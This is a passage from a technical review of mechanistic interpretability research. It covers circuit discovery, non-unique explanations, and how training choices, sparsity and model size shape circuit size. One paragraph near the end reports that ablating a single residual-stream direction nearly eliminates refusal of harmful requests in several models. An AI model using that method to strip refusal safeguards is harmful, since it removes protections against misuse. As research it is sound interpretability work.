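Many automatic searches remove connections one at a time and keep those whose removal does more damage than a set threshold. Every part of the remaining circuit is necessary by that threshold, but the circuit may not be the smallest one. Suppose a network outputs max(min(*a*, *b*), *c*). If the search removes *c* first, it ends with {*a*, *b*}, because removing either of these would then switch the output off. If it removes *a* first, it ends with {*c*}, which is half the size. The choice of threshold also affects circuit size. In the copying experiments, moving to the next threshold the researchers tested changed the size by a factor of two to three.

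Other methods rank connections by their estimated importance and keep a fixed share. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that such a circuit can be large enough to contain a second mechanism. Two of their tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in each box and then has to name the object in one of them. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using examples of one task, the other, or an equal mixture, and kept the top 5% of connections each time.

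| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The specialised circuits for addition and entity binding are nearly useless for each other's task, so the model probably handles the tasks differently. The mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the specialised ones. Of its connections, 28% are in both specialised circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit therefore contains 43% of the addition circuit but is equally faithful on addition. This suggests that more than half of the addition circuit was superfluous, unless connections from the entity-binding circuit happened to replace the missing ones.

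The experiment also shows a danger in relying on faithfulness. Someone who didn't know that the examples were mixed would see one faithful circuit and try to interpret it as one mechanism.

### Consistency across inputs

The same thing could happen within a single task if the model handles some inputs differently from others. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in an IOI sentence, or with passive instead of active verbs. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, which gave 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did.

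The seven pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because if only one circuit transfers, it may simply contain the other. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as untested hypotheses about mechanisms.

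Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured consistency input by input. They used six tasks with 1,000 inputs each and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each input, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its inputs. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, and once with MLP neurons. The ranges in the table come from two ways of estimating the effects.

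| Measurement | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 78 to 89% | 4 to 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 27 to 29 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers are consistent but hardly specific. Neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent, and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

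The low figure for neurons may come partly from the 10% rule. In these models, the rule selects 23,000 to 35,000 neurons for each input, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Most of the selected neurons probably matter little, and small differences between inputs could change which of them are selected. Li and Subramani also tried smaller shares, but even 1% is more than 2,000 neurons.

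By these percentages, roughly a thousand neurons did recur. Relative to ablating random sets of the same size, ablating these neurons typically did more damage than ablating the circuits of heads and layers. The exception was IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. For the other tasks, the results are at least as consistent with a stable core surrounded by neurons that vary from input to input as with a different mechanism for each input.

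### Is specificity a fair requirement?

The circuits of heads and layers lack specificity mainly because they share whole MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Ablating that much of a network would harm performance on almost any task. Li and Subramani got similar results with mean ablation, so the lack of specificity doesn't depend on replacing the outputs with zero.

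The search method influenced these circuits even more than the task did. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that two different methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Similar circuits for two tasks therefore don't show that the model solves them in the same way.

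Still, a good explanation can include parts that serve many purposes. A pocket calculator uses the same circuit to add and to multiply, and an explanation of how it multiplies has to include that circuit. Li and Subramani accept that language models may likewise reuse a few general operations. Specificity is essential, however, for changing one behaviour without affecting others. For example, ablating layers that every task needs can't remove a dangerous skill from a model without harming its other abilities.

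### Counting every explanation of a small network

Uniqueness is hard to test in a language model because nobody can check every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks small enough to check them all. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

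The researchers first tested every possible circuit by running it without the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way of labelling the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. There were 536 ways per circuit on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network implements it. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons so that every interchange intervention gave the predicted result. Both algorithms had such matches.

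No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation, and larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms.

Part of this abundance comes from how the researchers counted. They counted a circuit plus one useless connection as another circuit. They also required the labels to be logic gates, which can be a poor fit. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If everything above 0 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate. Both labels are simplified descriptions of the same sum rather than rival explanations.

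Real networks may also allow fewer competing explanations. When the researchers trained a small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they increased the number of gates from one to four. A language model has to learn far more tasks than that. But size alone doesn't solve the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers had 3,209 valid circuits.

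### Different circuits for the same computation

In a language model, researchers can at least repeat the search for a circuit and compare the results. Makou and colleagues ran the search three times for each kind of word in their copying task. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of word. But in every model, the circuits were about as accurate on each other's test data as on their own.

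The connections that seemed special to common or rare words were useful for all words. The researchers started with the connections they had found for every kind of word, then added those they had found for only one kind. The additions helped the other kinds 81 to 97% as much as they helped their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for at least three of the five sets of words alone matched a full circuit's accuracy almost exactly.

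Makou and colleagues checked whether these tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches under one rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore tell mechanisms apart, at least when they are as different as copying and memory.

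It is less certain that the circuits for common and rare words compute the answer in the same way. As further evidence that they do, Makou and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts with common and rare words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But they report this for the layer where swapping worked best, which was always in roughly the last fifth of the network. By then the stream may already contain the answer, in which case the result is little evidence about how the network computed it.

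The researchers list three possible reasons why the circuits differ. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally good, or the network may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. Establishing the third would require ablating several of the circuits separately and together.

### Would the method find a circuit anywhere?

If a search can return so many circuits, it might also return one from a network that has no mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks, in which a researcher applies the same method to copies of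 the network with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

is the estimated probability of getting such a score without any training. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper's own experiments concern classifiers trained on activations, not circuits. In one, classifiers had to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing in every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on activations from randomised copies of BERT. The randomised copies preserved enough information about the words for a classifier to use.

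Circuits need a slightly different version of this control. A network with random weights can't do IOI, so the comparison would have to be how well a circuit of the same size reproduces whatever the random network does. Makou and colleagues instead compared each copying circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size in the trained network, and the copying circuit always did better. This shows that not just any set of connections would work, but it can't show whether the search would also have found a good circuit in an untrained network.

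### Does non-uniqueness refute a circuit explanation?

Whether a set of components counts as the explanation depends on whether the alternatives can all be true together. In the max network they can, because either *a* or *b* can produce the output. Calling {*a*} "the circuit" is therefore wrong only in implying that it is the only one. A preference for small circuits can't decide between {*a*} and {*b*}, because the two are symmetric. Ablating one component at a time is more informative. The output stays on when *a* is ablated, so *a* can't be the whole mechanism, and the only explanation left is that either component is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for its own example with two sufficient pathways, where interventions on single components restored uniqueness but a preference for minimal circuits didn't.

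Circuits that share a core but differ in their less important connections are also compatible. The remedy in this case is to repeat the search and report what recurs, as Makou and colleagues recommend.

Incompatible explanations are a more serious problem. Suppose two explanations assign different roles to the same neurons, and both have passed every test so far. If they predict different results for some further intervention, at most one can be right, and running that intervention would rule out at least one. Until then, the tests are weak evidence for either, because a wrong explanation has also passed them. Non-uniqueness can therefore weaken the evidence for a circuit explanation without showing that the explanation is false.

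If the two algorithms predict the same result for every possible intervention, they may just be two descriptions of one computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. A realist could reply that the network still implements only one of the algorithms. Even if so, no experiment on the network could reveal which one.

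How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. One circuit is enough to show that a model can solve a task by a certain method. But a researcher has to find every relevant circuit to remove the ability, or to guarantee that the model never uses a certain kind of information.

Non-uniqueness doesn't support the argument from distribution, because a behaviour with many small circuits is a counterexample to premise 3, that distributed features have no small carrier. The objections that there are too many small circuits and that there are none can't both be right about the same behaviour and choice of components. The copying circuits are a less clear counterexample because they aren't very small. The average share of a model's connections they kept ranged from 2.8% in the largest model to 30.9% in the smallest, and each circuit had at least 400 connections.

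## Which networks and tasks have small circuits

One network can use a single attention head for a computation that another network, equally good at the task, spreads over several. The argument from distribution does not account for such differences between trained networks. The best way to find their cause is to change one thing about a network, such as its random seed or its training method, and measure the circuit again. Researchers have done this for several possible causes. Differences between tasks, or between small and large models, are harder to explain because many things change at once.

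### Ten training runs of one model

He and colleagues measured circuit size with interchange interventions. On IOI, they replaced the outputs of a set *S* of attention heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on a second prompt, which repeats the other name and so has the other answer. Let

μ(*S*) = share of prompt pairs on which the model then prefers the second prompt's answer

Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set for which μ(*S*) exceeds 0.9.

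By this definition, a circuit is a bottleneck in the computation that produces the answer. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set is three of the four S-inhibition heads. This set excludes the rest of that computation, including the name movers, which is one reason He and colleagues count three heads where Wang and colleagues listed 26.

The main experiment used ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each of four tasks, the researchers tested every head alone on 1,000 prompt pairs. They then built larger sets from the 24 heads with the largest effects, adding one head at a time and keeping the best combinations at each step, up to twelve heads per set.

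| Task | Accuracy | μ of the best single head | Size of the smallest sufficient set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91 to 99% | 24 to 99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |
| Subject-verb agreement ("is" or "are") | 95 to 99% | 15 to 84% | 2 in four runs, 3 in three, 4 in three |
| Pronoun gender ("she" or "he" after a name) | 98 to 100% | 10 to 54% | 2 in one run, 3 in five, 4 in four |
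| Induction (continuing a repeated pair of random words) | 99 to 100% | 1 to 17% | 12 in four runs, more than 12 in six |

The IOI sizes of one, two and three are exact, because the researchers tested each head on its own and, in the runs where they knew of no sufficient pair, all 10,296 pairs. In the run with five heads, which is the original Pythia-160m, they ruled out single heads and pairs, but the search could have missed a sufficient set of three or four. Someone who studied only this model would conclude that IOI takes about five heads, but in another run one head is enough on 99.4% of prompts.

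The threshold exaggerates some of these differences. In two of the four runs with a circuit size of two, the best single head reached 87% and 89%, so a threshold of 0.85 would have given them a size of one. But no reasonable threshold would remove the gap between those runs and the one whose best head reached 24%.

The seed had less effect in another set of models. He and colleagues tested five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their seeds, and each had exactly one sufficient pair of heads. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads, and its best pair worked on 47% of prompts. But OpenAI trained it separately, so the seed may not explain that difference.

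The seed also affected how localised the computation was in networks small enough to check completely. Thirty recurrent networks with six hidden units each, differing only in seed, learned to detect whether the input so far contained an odd number of 1s. All were perfectly accurate, but ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In the Pythia runs, the initial weights and the order of the data changed together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

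### Why do some tasks need more heads?

In Pythia-160m, circuit size depended more on the task than on the seed. Every run had a set of at most five heads for each of IOI, agreement and pronoun gender, but none had a set smaller than twelve for induction. The induction result is less certain, because a search that adds heads one at a time can miss a small set whose members only work together. Still, the best single head for induction never got above 17%, and in the ablation experiments on Pythia-2.8B, induction was also spread over hundreds of heads.

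Difficulty can't be the explanation, since all ten runs were at least 99% accurate on induction. Circuit size may instead depend on how much information the heads have to carry. Agreement and pronoun gender each depend on a single two-way distinction. IOI involves many names, but the S-inhibition heads can solve it mostly by signalling whether to avoid the first name or the second. In induction, the heads have to convey which of a large number of words is the answer. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it, for example by giving a model an induction task with only two possible continuations. The tasks also differ in the length and content of their prompts, so for now the link between task and circuit size is only a correlation.

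### Circuits that change while accuracy doesn't

He and colleagues also followed the original Pythia-160m run through training. From step 20,000 to the end at step 143,000, its accuracy on IOI stayed between 94 and 100%, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set they found grew from one head to five, and changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints.

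Small shifts in performance can change the measured circuit size. In one of the GPT-2-style models, the best pair of heads stayed between 93.7% and 96.3% late in training, but with a threshold of 95%, the circuit size went from two to three and back. Across the ten Pythia runs and four tasks, He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy. The circuit size at the 90% threshold changed in 66 of them, while the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. The most important head therefore usually stayed the same even when the circuit size changed.

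*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict this, but it also reports that heads change roles. The study followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. A head that continued sequences such as "11, 12" lost this function late in training, just as another head took it up.

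But the procedure for IOI stayed the same. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified heads by their roles and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. At the last step, ablating the name movers and copy-suppression heads had more than 70% of the effect of ablating every head that could influence the output directly. The scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%, and none shifted sharply after the circuit had formed.

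The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Tigges and colleagues counted a step as stable if any heads still performed it, regardless of which or how many, while He and colleagues counted the heads. A model can keep finding the repeated name and copying the other one while dividing that work among more heads. After further training, a published circuit's description of the steps is therefore likely to stay accurate longer than its list of heads. Tigges and colleagues showed this stability for one simple task in one family of models, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

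### Steering a network towards a distributed solution

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) controlled how many neurons took part in a computation, instead of relying on the uncontrolled changes that come from using a different seed. They trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums start again from 0 after 30, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. On this task, networks often memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In the solution, which is well understood, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and picks the answer whose angle fits best.

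During training, each neuron receives a learning signal, the gradient of its incoming weights. Under Adam, a common optimizer, some neurons get much stronger signals than others. Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals in the first hidden layer so that they all had the same strength, without changing their directions. They then estimated the number of neurons in use from the size *a* of each neuron's outgoing weights:

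effective neurons = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)² / (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ²)

If 100 neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and the rest have none, this gives 100.

The layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256 with ordinary training and 254 with equal signals. Both networks used the same angle-adding algorithm, and accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the effective number rose from 332 to 2,046. A neuron with large outgoing weights may not matter, so the researchers also applied the formula to the effect of ablating each neuron. By that measure, the share of the layer in use rose from 42% to 80%.

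The cause seems to be a competition between the learning signal and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training. A neuron drops out if its signal is too weak to offset the shrinkage. Two controls support this. When Sager and colleagues left the signals alone and adjusted each neuron's weight decay instead, the computation spread over 99% of the layer. When they equalised the signals but preserved each neuron's ratio of signal to decay, the computation used 57% of the layer, close to the 61% in ordinary training. Switching an already trained network to equal signals raised the share from 60% to over 95% within 300 passes through the data, and the network kept solving new sums.

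They then deleted neurons from both kinds of network without retraining:

| Test on the first hidden layer of 256 neurons | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting up to 80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% |
| Average accuracy while deleting up to 80%, largest outgoing weights first | 33% | 58% |
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy drops below 50% | 23 | 61 |
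| Share deleted, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Neurons deleted by a search for the least damaging ones, with accuracy still at 90% | 191 | 160 |

The distributed network tolerates damage better but is harder to prune than the concentrated one. The last row matters most for premise 3 because, after that search, the concentrated network does the task with 65 neurons and the distributed one with 96, so they differ much less in how many neurons they need than in how many they use. In the wider layer, where both networks started at 99.8% accuracy, the search left 33 to 98 neurons in the concentrated networks and 138 to 229 in the distributed ones. A network that uses 2,046 neurons almost equally can therefore do the task at 95% accuracy with 7 to 11% of them. Many different sets of that size would probably work, which makes the network both distributed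 and redundant.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that neither the task nor the algorithm determines how spread out a computation is. It is less certain how much the mechanism matters for language models, because its effect depends on the type of weight decay. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of MLP neurons were nearly unused when weight decay worked as in the main experiments, compared with 0.9% under AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies the decay separately and is standard for language models.

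### Training with few connections

Another way to get small circuits is to restrict the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

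Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels and residual-stream coordinates that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. They required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

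Part of the factor of 16 comes from measuring circuit size mainly by counting connections. In a dense model almost every possible connection has some weight, so a circuit with the same number of neurons has many more connections than one in a sparse model. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to trace, but the factor of 16 doesn't mean that 16 times fewer neurons take part.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, which makes it simpler than most circuits in the literature. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and the other for its kind. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal.

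A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to choose the wrong number of brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction of a new failure is stronger evidence than a good ablation score, because the researchers didn't select the circuit to predict that failure. However, their short description of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

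Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. If the total number of parameters stays the same, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment on this work, one of the researchers describes having to train such models from scratch as a downside they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

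The circuits may also be unfaithful to the full model. The search selects a circuit for doing the task, not for doing it the way the full model does, so it could find parts that solve the task by a method the model doesn't normally use. Ablating the circuit severely harmed the model, which shows that those parts are necessary but not that they work the same way in the full model as in the circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication, reproduces the main results but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. They add that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

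Gao and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether a sparse model could explain an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of the dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. Changing a second signal, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models seem to share some features, but the dense model may still compute them with far more parts.

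### Training with few active neurons

One can also limit how many neurons are active at a time, instead of limiting connections. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did this in a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but at every token the model keeps only the eight strongest activations and sets the rest to zero.

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons left on. It also kept 20% when those 11 were ablated and all the others were left on, so the circuit isn't complete. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

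These numbers are far smaller than the 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but the comparison is unfair. Each of the new circuits explains one prediction on the same prompt that the search used to choose its neurons, while the agreement circuits had to work on new sentences. The sparse model also has few neurons to choose from, with at most about 400 nonzero activations across five layers and about ten tokens.

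The cost in ability was moderate. The sparse model predicted text about as well as a dense one with an eighth as many neurons per layer. In a set of 35 models, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and *K* is the number of active neurons. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight costs no accuracy if the layers also become about 2.3 times as wide. All 35 models had the same random seed, so the spread between seeds is unknown, and the formula may not hold for larger models or more varied text.

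Sparsity made single neurons easier to describe. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron would be active on a new text 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for the dense model with the same loss, and 67% for a dense model with the same width. The comparison with the same-width model is the most useful because the two models differ only in the limit on active neurons.

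Korznikov and colleagues also did the reverse, training an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one sparse layer with 8,192. Most of the activity associated with a given sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron carried parts of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including words for parts of the body and expressions of time.

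In small image classifiers, by contrast, Cammarata saw neurons that covered broader concepts rather than unrelated ones. The training goals may explain the difference. The dense layer was trained to copy the outputs of a layer that already had thousands of separate features, whereas a small network trained from scratch can learn fewer, broader ones. The dense layer was also narrower and lacked the limit on active neurons, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes.

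### From small models to larger ones

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Tigges and colleagues found some evidence that such results extend to larger models, at least within one family. In models of different sizes, name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training and the steps of the IOI procedure were largely the same, although the smallest model that could do the task did not use duplicate token heads.

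Their circuits did contain more heads and MLP layers in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.9 for completing years, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronoun gender. The lower figures are weak evidence because they come from only a handful of model sizes. Larger models also have more parts, so a circuit can grow and still become a smaller share of the network, as the copying circuits of Makou and colleagues did.

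He and colleagues measured circuit size in seven newer models, which have up to 7.6 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. They couldn't test every set of heads in these models, so they report a range. The upper end is the smallest set that passed the 0.9 threshold in a statistical test, and everything below the lower end failed. The table shows the four models from the Qwen2.5 family, all at least 99% accurate on the tasks shown.

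| Parameters | Heads in the model | IOI | Capital of a country | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 336 | 3 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 billion | 336 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 billion | 576 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| 7.6 billion | 784 | 2 to 7 | not tested | not tested |

Small sufficient sets therefore also exist in larger models. The upper limits for IOI rise steadily with model size, but the lower limits don't. The rise may only mean that small sets are harder to find in larger models, especially since the search in the largest model was less thorough. Recalling a capital takes two or three heads here, although Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons take part in factual recall. These findings are compatible because, at the last token, a few heads can pass on information that many neurons helped produce.

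Of the behaviours studied in these models, refusing harmful requests used the fewest components, counting directions in the residual stream as components. Five of the models refused 65 to 91% of such requests. After He and colleagues removed a single direction at every layer and token, the models refused at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94% of harmless requests. This shows that one direction controls refusal, but the models may still use many components to recognise a harmful request.

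The choice of tasks limits what can be concluded from these results about large models in general. IOI, capitals and multiple-choice questions all have short, definite answers, and the researchers kept only the model-task combinations with high accuracy. They didn't repeat the induction test, the one task for which they had found no small set in Pythia-160m.

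## Explaining a computation that has no small circuit

Even if the argument from distribution is right that circuit explanations don't apply to trained networks, these networks may still have a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of the steps that lead from input to output. Sager and colleagues trained networks to use nearly every neuron for modular addition. These networks had no short list of important neurons, but they still used an algorithm that a person can state in a sentence, adding angles on a circle just as the concentrated networks did.

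*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one feature should check whether the wider population also carries that feature, and one who finds a population-wide pattern should check whether a few neurons would be enough. An explanation can also stay the same at one level while its parts change at another. For example, separately trained SAEs can learn different features that together occupy the same subspaces.

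### Arithmetic as a sum of simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The main example, Llama 3 8B, reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it never receives the separate digits that people use in written subtraction.

Interchange interventions showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. The score is somewhat lenient because it compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can do well even if it ranks another number slightly higher. Because the circuit includes whole MLP layers, it also doesn't explain how the model subtracts.

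Nikankin and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons in those later layers separately for each of the four basic operations. The top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness. These are only about 0.7% of the model's MLP neurons, so the computation is localised relative to the size of the network. But 3,200 is 16 times as many neurons as subject-verb agreement needed in a closely related model, and too many for anyone to keep track of what each one does.

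An explanation is still possible because most of these neurons follow a few kinds of rule. One neuron fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, firing, for example, when it is even. These neurons often pass this information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one kind of rule.

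No single rule can subtract, but together they can pick out an answer. Suppose that on "226 − 68 =" three neurons each add 1 to the logits of some numbers:

- The first promotes numbers from 150 to 180.
- The second promotes numbers from 140 to 160.
- The third promotes numbers that end in 8.

Then 158 gains 3, and every other number gains at most 2. No neuron contains the rule for subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two ablation experiments. In the first, they zeroed all the neurons that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and for most rules it fell less on other prompts. The account predicts a partial drop because the remaining rules still favour the right answer. In the second, they worked out which rules should apply to a prompt using only its numbers and correct answer, then ablated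 the neurons that best fitted those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Zero ablation can exaggerate a neuron's importance, but the comparison neurons were ablated the same way. The difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that a researcher can predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

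The account is much less useful for predicting mistakes. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. Those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, but the difference is probably too small to show in advance which sums will fail. The researchers chose the kinds of rule by looking at activation patterns, and they caution that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

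### A formula for distributed vectors

A short formula can also describe how a network stores information, even if that information is spread across every coordinate of its activations. To reverse a list or understand a sentence, a network must record both which items are present and where they are. Adding one vector per word isn't enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

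McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had proposed in 1990. It combines a vector *f* for each item with a vector *r* for the item's role, such as "first letter" or "subject":

encoding = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

The symbol ⊗ means that every number in *f* multiplies every number in *r*. The matrix *W* and the constants *b* are the same for all inputs.

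For example, suppose two-letter lists use A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, with the roles (1, 0) for the first letter and (0, 1) for the second. Before *W* is applied, "CA" is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and "AC" is (1, 3). If *W* replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, and *b* is zero, "CA" becomes (4, 2) and "AC" becomes (4, −2).

Both coordinates now depend on both letters, so neither coordinate alone identifies a letter. A later layer can still recover the first letter by adding the coordinates and halving the result, which gives 3, or C, for "CA". A researcher who knows the formula can also change just one letter by editing both coordinates. For example, adding (1, −1) to the encoding of "CA" gives (5, 1), which is the encoding of "CB".

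To test whether a trained network stores information this way, McCoy and colleagues did the following:

1. Choose the items and roles that the network might use.
2. Adjust the vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's activations.
3. Put the formula's results in place of those activations and let the rest of the network run.
4. Check whether the network still gives the right answer.

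Distributed alignment search fits its directions to produce a target output. Here the researchers fitted the formula only to the activations, so the output provides a separate test.

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every combination of task and architecture. The formula did badly when all letters had the same role, and also when roles were based on neighbouring letters, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 positional ones. The formula's success therefore isn't just a result of having many adjustable numbers.

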